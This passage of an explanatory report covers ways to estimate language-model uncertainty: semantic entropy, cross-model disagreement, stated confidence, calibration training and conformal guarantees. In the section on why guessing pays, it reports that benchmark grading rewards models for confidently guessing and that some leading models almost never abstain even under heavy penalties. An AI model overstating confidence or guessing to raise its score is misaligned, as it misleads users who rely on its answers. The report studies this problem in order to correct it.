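A simpler measure is the number of distinct meanings among the answers. Lin, Trivedi and Sun give the example of asking which city Zeus was the patron god of. The answers "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth" contain two meanings. The count doesn't reflect how often each meaning occurs. The drug-dose example has three meanings, but so would a 4–3–3 split, which shows much less certainty. Still, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* reports that two estimates of the number of meanings detected wrong answers better than many methods that are more complicated.

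Answers can also partly agree. "Olympia" and "Greece" are related but not equivalent, so the choice to put them in the same group or in different groups is arbitrary. Graph measures instead give each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1. They treat each answer as a point in a network and each similarity as the weight of the link between two points.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun derive a continuous count of meanings from this network. Let W be the table of similarities and D a diagonal matrix containing its row sums. Then

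L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

number of meanings ≈ Σ_k max(0, 1 − λ_k)

where I is the identity matrix and the λ_k are the eigenvalues of L. If every similarity is 0 or 1 and the answers form clean groups, the result is exactly the number of groups, or three for the drug doses. For just two answers with similarity s, it simplifies to 2/(1 + s). Unrelated answers count as two meanings, identical ones as one, and answers with a similarity of 0.5 as 1.33.

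Another measure is 1 minus the average similarity between answers. Comparing each of the ten drug-dose answers with all ten, including itself, gives 1 − (7² + 2² + 1²)/100 = 0.46.

Graded similarity matters more as answers get longer. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue that semantic entropy becomes less effective for full-sentence answers because it ignores differences within a group of answers and the distance between groups. Once a program has the table of similarities, calculating several measures takes little extra computation, and *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) recommends combining them.

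### Errors that a model repeats

All these measures fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) studied such errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. Compared with smaller models, larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

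They then tested detectors on four models. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. It can fall below chance because correct answers sometimes vary and so get higher entropy than self-consistent errors, which by definition do not vary. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

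Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied high agreement among 50 sampled answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those. A small exploratory test of Claude Opus 4.7 also found a 36% error rate at high agreement. Some GPQA questions may be ambiguous or have wrong reference answers, which would inflate these error rates, but an operator still could not treat 80% agreement as an 80% chance of being right.

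### Changing the question

Repeated sampling changes only the random draws, not the prompt, so it can miss errors caused by the prompt's wording. Paraphrasing the question can reveal these errors, because an answer that depends on the wording is likely to change with it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending semantic entropy with rephrasing, which would work like cross-examination.

Ding shuffled the answer options in 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did for 56%. Some of the models' apparent confidence therefore came from the position of an option.

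A paraphrase must preserve the question's meaning. "What is the usual dose?" and "What is the maximum dose?" have different correct answers, so disagreement between the answers does not measure reliability. Paraphrasing also will not reveal an error that the model repeats for every version of the question.

### Asking other models

A different model may not have learned the same falsehood. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

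*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) extends semantic entropy to several models by pooling their answers. If one model always gives one dose and a second model always gives another, each model's entropy is zero, but the entropy of their pooled answers is not. The difference is the epistemic term in the formula given earlier.

In March 2026, MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* described a similar method based on graded similarity. The underlying paper, by Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, defines three quantities:

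aleatoric = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers  
total = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of a set of models  
epistemic = total − aleatoric

Suppose a model always answers 50 mg, as does one of four comparison models, while the other three always answer 5 mg. If matching doses have a similarity of 1 and different doses 0, the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is 0.75, for a total of 0.75. As with any single-model measure, the aleatoric part also includes some epistemic uncertainty, but this does not affect the total, because the similarity among the model's own answers cancels out when the two parts are added.

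Hamidieh and colleagues used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers (Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) and 100 prompts from each of ten tasks. They compared ten answers from one model with answers from all five models, two from each, so both methods used ten answers. The table shows the AUROC for six of the tasks, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Ten answers from one model | Two answers from each of five models |
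|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions combining several facts) | 0.582 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.659 | 0.800 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.817 |
| NQ-open (Google searches) | 0.676 | 0.727 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.617 | 0.651 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.533 | 0.557 |

The CoQA gain is less certain than it looks, because the models got only three to seven of the 100 questions wrong. The HotpotQA gain is based on many more errors. On SimpleQA, the total score also raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models.

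More samples from one model did not close the gap. In a separate TriviaQA test, increasing the number of Gemma's own answers from five to twenty raised its AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.71, while using one answer from each of the five models gave 0.84. Among the 5% of cases in which a model's own answers agreed most, wrong answers still disagreed more with other models' answers than right ones did.

Comparison with weaker models can make a good model look unreliable. On GSM8K, Llama was the most accurate of the five models, but the total score lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. The method also works less well when many different answers are acceptable, as in summarisation. On TriviaQA, however, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters improved the estimates for a Qwen model with 32 billion.

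Different models can also share a mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered multiple-choice questions wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 9.6% from Tan and colleagues is compatible with this because it is a share of all the questions that one model got consistently wrong, including those the other got right. Multiple-choice questions also have few wrong options, which makes matching wrong answers more likely.

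*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so comparing their answers may become less informative as models improve. Disagreement between models is a good reason to check an answer, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In the Colombian test, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

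### Cost and delay

OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford group behind the Nature paper, says that about five samples are usually enough. It estimates that the whole process, including the comparisons, takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer. The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, so ten answers need from nine comparisons if all agree to 45 if all differ. Each comparison checks whether each answer entails the other.

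SelfCheckGPT's yes-or-no version takes more computation. Its test passages had about eight sentences each, so checking every sentence against 20 samples took about 160 model calls per passage. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings only from 0.78 to 0.76.

Running samples in parallel reduces the delay but not the total computation. Hamidieh and colleagues measured 244 seconds for a TriviaQA run with ten samples from one model on a single graphics processor. Two samples from each of five models took 392 seconds on the same processor, mainly because it had to load each model in turn. With five processors, this took about 78 seconds. An operator can also stop sampling once the answers agree. In Ding's simulation, this reduced the average from 50 samples to about 20 without increasing the error rate of the majority answer. The semantic entropy probes described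 earlier avoid repeated sampling, with some loss of accuracy.

### Mistakes in judging equivalence

The entailment model, which compares meanings, can split equivalent answers, which raises the entropy and causes false alarms, or merge different answers, which lowers the entropy and hides errors. In the drug-dose example, if three of the seven correct answers said "five milligrams" and the model put them in a separate group, the entropy would rise from 0.80 to 1.28. If it instead merged 50 mg with 5 mg, the entropy would fall from 0.80 to 0.50.

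Answers containing numbers can be hard to group by meaning. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that standard entailment models often fail to recognise "20" and "twenty" as equivalent. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which the program separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", although the difference probably did not matter for the question. It also made the opposite mistake, treating "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames.

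Units carry the same risks. "5 mg" and "5,000 micrograms" belong together, but "5 mg" and "5 micrograms" differ by a factor of a thousand. Simpler measures based on shared words also miss negation. "Take it with food" and "Do not take it with food" give opposite instructions but score 0.67 for similarity because they share four of their six distinct words. Entailment models are designed partly to detect such contradictions.

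Ordinary code can prevent some of these mistakes by converting number words to digits and doses to a common unit before the comparison. OATML also recommends checking the groupings on real examples from the intended use. For a medicine app, those examples should include pairs of doses that differ by a single zero.

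## Can a model say how sure it is?

Asking a model how sure it is requires only a short addition to the prompt. This takes far less computation than sampling ten answers, and it works even when the provider returns only text. But the model produces "90% sure" by the same next-token prediction as the rest of its output, so there is no guarantee that nine in ten such answers are right.

### Ways of asking

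Developers can prompt a model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, choose from a labelled scale running from "no chance" to "almost certain", or include a hedge such as "probably" in its answer. For multiple-choice questions, they can request a probability for every option. They can also make the request in a second call that gives the model its own answer to assess.

A model's confidence score means something different depending on whether the model gives it before or after writing out its reasoning. Beforehand, the model has only the question, so the score can only estimate how often the model solves similar questions. Afterwards, the score can also reflect the particular answer and the steps that led to it.

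The format in which a model reports its confidence can affect whether the report is useful at all. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested Google's Gemma 4 31B on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. When asked for its confidence as a number, the model answered 100 more than 98% of the time, although it got over half the questions wrong. When it used a scale of ten labelled steps, its reported confidence varied enough to analyse.

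Early studies disagreed about how far to trust a model's stated confidence. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in arithmetic answers, and found that these statements were reasonably calibrated. In 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that the stated confidence of assistants trained with human feedback, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found the same year that stated confidence was usually too high and clustered at round numbers. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) cites an example of the incoherence they reported, in which a model can give one answer with 100% confidence and, on a second attempt, a different answer with 95%.

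### Hard questions and easy ones

Newer models are still overconfident on average, but most are underconfident on easy questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and registered their analysis plan in advance. Across six sets of questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. On the easier science trivia and reading comprehension questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

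Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US life tables. On average, the models gave a probability of 34.2% for the one-year window, where the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year window, where it was 92.0%.

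Confidence therefore moved in the right direction, but not far enough. Subtracting nine points from every stated confidence would fix the average but worsen the underconfidence on easy questions. Stretching the scale could work better, but fitting that correction requires labelled examples from the intended use.

Models that reason before answering did much better on LifeEval. Their ECE averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others, and their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48. Their guesses were hardly any better, so the improvement was almost entirely in the confidence. LifeEval is a favourable case, though, because a model can judge how hard the question is from the width of the window, and it would have no such number when reading a blurred photograph of a medicine label.

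### Hedging words

Michael and colleagues discarded 54 responses in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them. A program that receives ordinary prose has the same problem, since it cannot act on "probably" without knowing what level of confidence the word represents. An operator can map such words to confidence levels if the model uses them consistently enough, even if people use them differently.

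Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tried to compile one for each of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For every sentence in a response, they sampled further responses to the same question and counted how many contradicted it. The value of a hedge is then an average over all the sentences that contain it:

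value of a hedge = average of (1 − share of sampled responses that contradict the sentence)

On new questions from the same dataset, the dictionary's values differed from the model's measured confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different dataset, they differed by 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a dictionary compiled from trivia questions would be a poor guide to its confidence in answers about medicines.

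Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges barely differed in value, with a standard deviation within a dataset of only about 8% of the mean. A dictionary that gives nearly the same value for every word is easy to get right, but it has the same defect as a constant confidence score.

Most models ranked their expressions in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of that similarity came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left these out, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A program would probably do better to treat any hedge as a warning than to distinguish "likely" from "possibly". The study compared hedges with the model's consistency, not with the truth. Because a model can repeat a mistake, the program would still miss some errors.

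### Does the model act on its confidence?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that a model's stated confidence helps predict whether it will abstain from answering a question. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and the recorded probability predicted which ones far better than the difficulty of the question did. At a probability of about 77%, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. Adding stated confidence, which the researchers collected separately, improved the prediction in all four models they tested.

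To test for cause and effect, the researchers altered the hidden state of Gemma 3 27B. They subtracted its average hidden state on 25 low-confidence questions from its average on 25 high-confidence ones, then added the resulting direction, or its opposite, while the model processed new questions. At the strongest settings, the model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. The accuracy of the answers it gave changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. However, "high confidence" here meant a large margin over the option to abstain, so the direction may partly encode the decision whether to abstain.

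The study also tested instructing models to answer only above a given confidence. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it did not apply the threshold accurately. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The same prompt had almost no effect on Gemma at thresholds below 80%, and the researchers had to generate 20 paraphrases to find a better one. An operator who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" into a prompt therefore cannot assume the model will apply a 90% threshold.

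Kumaran's later study examined what stated confidence measures. Eight models, four of them reasoning models, answered questions and stated their confidence, with no mention of any later decision. Each model then received its own answer and either committed to it or replaced it with "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the stated confidence predicted the decision with how well it predicted correctness:

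gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

The gap averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format. The gap for token probabilities was indistinguishable from zero. In the four models without reasoning, stated confidence also predicted correctness less well than token probabilities did, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68 compared with 0.62 to 0.80.

Confidence can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even when it is simply a rough estimate of being right. If a model abstained whenever its confidence fell below a cut-off, for example, its confidence would predict abstention perfectly, however rough the estimate. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64 on the labelled scale,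 but its median for correctness was 0.49, which is chance, so it contained no useful information about whether the answer was right. Kumaran interprets the remainder as a separate readiness to commit, but it could equally be noise that affects both the stated confidence and the decision to abstain.

The hidden state of Gemma 4 showed a similar imbalance. A linear probe applied immediately after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66.

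The two studies' findings are compatible, because confidence can control whether a model answers and still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Their interpretations differ on one point. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence predicted abstention independently of token probabilities, and suggested that models can detect errors using information those probabilities miss. The later results count against this suggestion for models without reasoning, because the part of stated confidence that was independent of token probabilities did not track correctness.

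The evidence for reasoning models is less clear. They showed the same gap, but their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of the seven available comparisons. For these models, stated confidence may still be the best signal that needs little computation. An operator should validate it against labelled answers, because a model may consistently abstain when its stated confidence is low even if that confidence doesn't predict whether its answers are right.

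### Why guessing pays

The way models are graded rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in 2025 that most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns none. On 100 four-option questions about which a model has learned nothing, guessing earns about 25 points and declining earns zero. Training aimed at raising such scores also rewards guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, also warns that this grading encourages models and their developers to attempt every question.

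A penalty for wrong answers changes the arithmetic. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score is

p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the grader sets k = t/(1 − t). This gives a penalty of one point for a threshold of 50%, three points for 75% and nine points for 90%. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the threshold in the question, so that a model can tell which policy will earn the best score.

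Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer does not ensure that it responds to that penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that several leading models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was so high that abstaining often was the best policy. GPT-4o did respond when Kumaran and colleagues gave it a confidence threshold directly. A model given only a penalty has to work out the threshold itself, and it may fail at that step.

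### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also change the reward during training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually rewards correctness alone, so a model earns the same reward whatever confidence it states. An additional reward can depend on the stated confidence p and the outcome c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = 1 − (p − c)²

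This is the Brier score turned into a reward. If the answer's real chance of being right is q, the average reward is highest when p = q. With q = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.79, while stating 1 gives 0.70. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. In 2025, Damani and colleagues used such a reward in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

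In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The target for the first statement is the share of sampled attempts at the same problem that succeed, and the target for the second is whether that particular answer is right. They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematical problems, then tested them on new problems and on other subjects. The table shows results for the larger model, using the confidence stated after the answer where there are two.

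| Training | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Maths: accuracy | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: AUROC | GPQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output format only | 0.137 | 0.609 | 75.1% | 0.248 | 0.626 | 54.0% | 0.887 |
| Reward for correctness | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% | 0.400 | 0.503 | 59.9% | 0.942 |
| RLCR | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% | 0.130 | 0.618 | 42.8% | 0.437 |
| CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% | 0.025 | 0.731 | 58.0% | 0.399 |

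Rewarding correctness alone made the model more accurate but its stated confidence less reliable. On GPQA, that confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On mathematics, both calibration rewards, RLCR and CALIBER, reversed most of this decline with a small loss of accuracy. On GPQA, RLCR lost 17 percentage points of accuracy, compared with two for CALIBER. The mathematics results are somewhat optimistic because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which version of each trained model to report. The other tests do not have this problem.

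Matching each statement to its own target seems to matter most on unfamiliar subjects. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the larger model's ECE on GPQA rose from 0.025 to 0.143. Confidence changed only modestly after reasoning. On the unfamiliar tests, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong.

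The larger model answered only about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and even after CALIBER its ECE was 0.40. Training on mathematical problems had reduced its overconfidence about obscure facts, but the model remained far too confident in most of its answers.

Training with these rewards also does not teach a model to decline to answer. If a right answer earns one point in addition to the calibration reward, an answer with a chance q of being right earns 1 + q² on average when the model states that chance honestly. When unsure, the model therefore scores best by giving its most likely answer and labelling it as doubtful, so the system around it has to decide whether to show that answer to the user.

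### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience measures whether models decline when they do not know. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions with open answers. With N questions, C right answers and E wrong ones, the firm calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = E / (N − C)

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including refusals.

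Leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis's October 2026 announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

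The firm now counts this behaviour in its overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%. If a model gets half the questions right and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, one more guess raises its index on average only if the guess has more than a two-in-three chance of being right. If only accuracy counted, a guess with any chance of being right would raise the score on average.

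A model with a lower hallucination rate than another can still get a larger share of its answers wrong. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 8, while model B gets 30 right, gets 7 wrong and declines 63. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions answered wrongly or declined, so it is 12/20, or 60%, for model A and 7/70, or 10%, for model B. Yet 13% of model A's answers are wrong, compared with 19% of model B's.

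The rate measures abstention, not calibration, because the formula doesn't include confidence scores. Model A might state 5% confidence in each of its 12 wrong answers, which would let a program filter them out, but its rate would still be 60%. Model B's rate would still be 10% even if it stated 100% confidence in each of its 7 wrong answers.

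## Can an uncertainty score carry a statistical guarantee?

A system needs a threshold to act on any of the scores described so far, and a threshold chosen by eye doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the average error rate below a target. It works with any score, even a badly calibrated one, but it assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones in a precise sense. That assumption often fails when language models are deployed.

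### Choosing the threshold

The usual version, split conformal prediction, sets aside some labelled cases for calibration. For multiple-choice questions, the score of an option can be one minus the probability the model gives it, so a high score means a poor fit. The developer then takes four steps:

1. Compute the score of the right option for each of n calibration questions.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
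3. Take the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where α is the error target and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For each new question, return every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration questions and a 10% target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For a question whose options have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08, it returns the first two. If one option has a probability of 0.96, it returns only that option. The size of the set is a runtime uncertainty estimate, but the guarantee applies to coverage, the probability that the set contains the right answer.

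### Why the threshold works

The proof needs exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 99 calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. If there are no ties, the score of the new question's right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the right answer whenever that score is among the lowest 90, which has a probability of 90/100. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), so

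1 − α ≤ coverage < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

Very small calibration sets give no useful threshold. With eight cases and a 10% target, k is nine, but there is no ninth score, so the system has to return every option. A 1% target needs at least 99 cases.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new questions. A system calibrated on one particular set may therefore have long-run coverage above or below 90%. The standard deviation across calibration sets is about three percentage points with 99 independent cases and about one point with 999.

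The proof holds for any score, even a poor one. Random scores would also give 90% coverage, but the system would return about nine in ten options for every question. Scores that better separate correct answers from incorrect ones make the sets smaller. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 studies that apply conformal methods to language models. They expected methods that use token probabilities to do best, but methods without them tended to have smaller sets and coverage closer to the target. The comparison spans different tasks and models, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the evidence that post-training distorts token probabilities.

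### Sets of sampled answers

Free text has no fixed list of options to score, so Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) built one by sampling in *Conformal Language Modeling*. Their program discards a sampled answer if it is too similar to one already in the set or its estimated quality is too low. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples.

This procedure has three thresholds, which Quach and colleagues chose together by a method called Learn then Test. For each combination of thresholds, the program counts the calibration prompts for which the set contained no acceptable answer. It then computes how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were at the target ε:

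p = P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ number of failures)

With 100 prompts and a 10% target, four failures give p = 0.024 and five give p = 0.058, so a single combination tested at the 5% level passes with at most four failures. Testing ten combinations makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% by ten, which allows each combination at most two failures. If no combination passes, the system abstains. This stricter test gives a stronger guarantee. With 95% confidence over the random draw of calibration data, the system's failure rate on new prompts is at most 10%.

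Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia, using models that are now old, such as LLaMA-13B. The average failure rate never exceeded the target. For the X-ray task, they counted a generated report as acceptable if a labelling program gave it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report, so the guarantee does not cover mistakes that leave those labels unchanged.

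Sampling also cannot supply an answer that the model never gives. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of being right, four attempts would be enough for 90% coverage. With a 10% chance, it would take 22, which is more than the limit of 20. No number of samples would help with the self-consistent errors described earlier. Even when the set contains a right answer, the user still has to pick it out.

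Li, Zhao and Huai (2026), in *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*, extended the procedure to models that write out their reasoning. A set of responses counts as successful only if at least one response has both the right answer and reasoning that passes a separate check. They calibrated on 1,500 questions about images, and the measured failure rates met the error targets of 30%, 40% and 50%. At the 40% target, sets from the model LMM-R1 averaged 2.76 responses on CLEVR-Math, a collection of visual arithmetic problems, compared with 5.00 for an earlier method. The error targets are far looser than a clinic would accept, and the method has not been tried on medical data.

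### Removing doubtful claims

For users who want one answer instead of a set, a system can delete the doubtful parts of an answer. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed splitting an answer into separate claims, scoring each claim for risk, and keeping only those that score below a threshold. Later work such as *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) builds on this method.

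To calibrate the threshold, a developer finds the lowest risk score among the false claims in each labelled answer. Suppose an answer about a medicine has four claims with risk scores of 0.05, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and only the claim at 0.30 is false. Any threshold below 0.30 would remove the false claim. With 99 labelled answers and a 10% target, the developer sets the threshold at the tenth lowest of these per-answer scores. By the same ranking argument as before, a new answer has a 90% chance of containing only true claims after the deletions. If the threshold were 0.12, the program would delete three of the four claims about the medicine, two of them true.

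An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested claim removal on biographies, mathematics and search questions, with reference text supplied to the model. At high targets, the filtered answers were often empty or uninformative. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn et al., 2026) found that, at a target of only 80%, the standard method deleted 82% of the correct claims in answers from Mistral 7B and left an average of 3.7 claims per answer.

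Weak risk scores explain much of this loss. The best score Rubashevskii and colleagues tried on Mistral had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.36, compared with 0.19 for random scores. A larger language model does not necessarily score claims better. In Chen and colleagues' tests on biographies, a small entailment model matched or outperformed language models asked to rate each claim, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

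Deleting claims can also make an answer more dangerous. If the program keeps "take 5 mg" but deletes "never with alcohol", every remaining claim may be true, and the guarantee would still hold.

### Limiting errors among the answers given

A system that abstains needs a limit on the error rate among the cases it answers, and ordinary coverage does not provide one. Suppose the prediction sets miss the right answer in 10% of all cases, and the system answers only when the set has a single member, which happens in 20% of cases. All the misses could fall among the cases it answers, and half of its answers would then be wrong.

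Learn then Test can set this limit directly. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts errors only among the calibration cases that the system would answer. If there are 100 of these and four answers are wrong, the binomial calculation again gives p = 0.024 for a 10% limit. A stricter threshold leaves fewer answered cases, so a system that rarely answers needs a large calibration set.

Conformal risk control, one of two related methods that Ashby and colleagues describe, replaces the yes-or-no failure with a graded loss, such as the share of relevant findings that a report omits. It requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The error rate among answered cases does not meet this requirement. If a system gets one of ten answers wrong and a stricter threshold withholds one of the correct answers, the error rate rises from 10% to about 11%.

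Conformal selection works on a batch, such as a day's draft reports. It compares each draft's score with the scores of labelled cases and releases a subset in which the expected share of bad drafts stays below a target.

### An average can hide a group

Coverage of 90% is an average over cases, which statisticians call marginal coverage. A clinic could have 95% coverage for nine tenths of its patients and 45% for the rest. Conditional coverage would hold separately for every possible patient, but Ashby and colleagues note that achieving it exactly is impossible with a finite sample. The guaranteed rate is therefore closer to a design-time error rate than to an estimate for one patient, even though the size of the set varies from case to case.

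A developer can calibrate separately for groups chosen in advance, such as children and adults, but each group then needs enough labelled cases of its own. An uncertainty wrapper, a method from safety engineering, instead gives an upper limit on the error rate among cases with similar conditions.

Rubashevskii and colleagues adjusted the threshold to the prompt without using group labels. They trained a small neural network on part of the calibration data to predict, from a prompt's embedding, how high the threshold could be for that prompt. They then divided the risk scores by this prediction and ran ordinary conformal calibration on the rest of the data. Poor predictions would not invalidate the average guarantee, because the network was fixed before that calibration began.

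They compared methods on eight subjects, such as landmarks, films and biographies, with 300 answers per subject. Two of the methods used the subject label. One calibrated each subject separately. The other, which John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2024, also improves the risk scores. The table shows how often the filtered answers contained only true claims. The target was 80%.

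| Method | Mistral 7B: lowest and highest subject | Mistral 7B: average gap from target | Gemma 3 12B: lowest and highest subject | Gemma 3 12B: average gap from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 73.3% to 85.6% | 3.6 points | 65.1% to 87.7% | 6.5 points |
| Threshold adapted to the prompt | 79.0% to 81.5% | 0.9 points | 77.7% to 81.4% | 0.9 points |
| Separate threshold for each subject | 79.7% to 80.8% | 0.3 points | 79.3% to 81.0% | 0.5 points |
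| Cherian, Gibbs and Candès | 80.5% to 82.4% | 1.6 points | 81.2% to 82.8% | 2.1 points |

With a single threshold, coverage for Gemma's answers about artworks was 15 points below the target, although average coverage across all subjects met it. The adaptive threshold removed most of the unevenness between subjects and deleted about the same share of correct claims as the single threshold. However, its coverage for a given subject varied more between random splits of the data, typically by about six points compared with three or four for the single threshold. A deployed system could therefore still miss the target for one subject.

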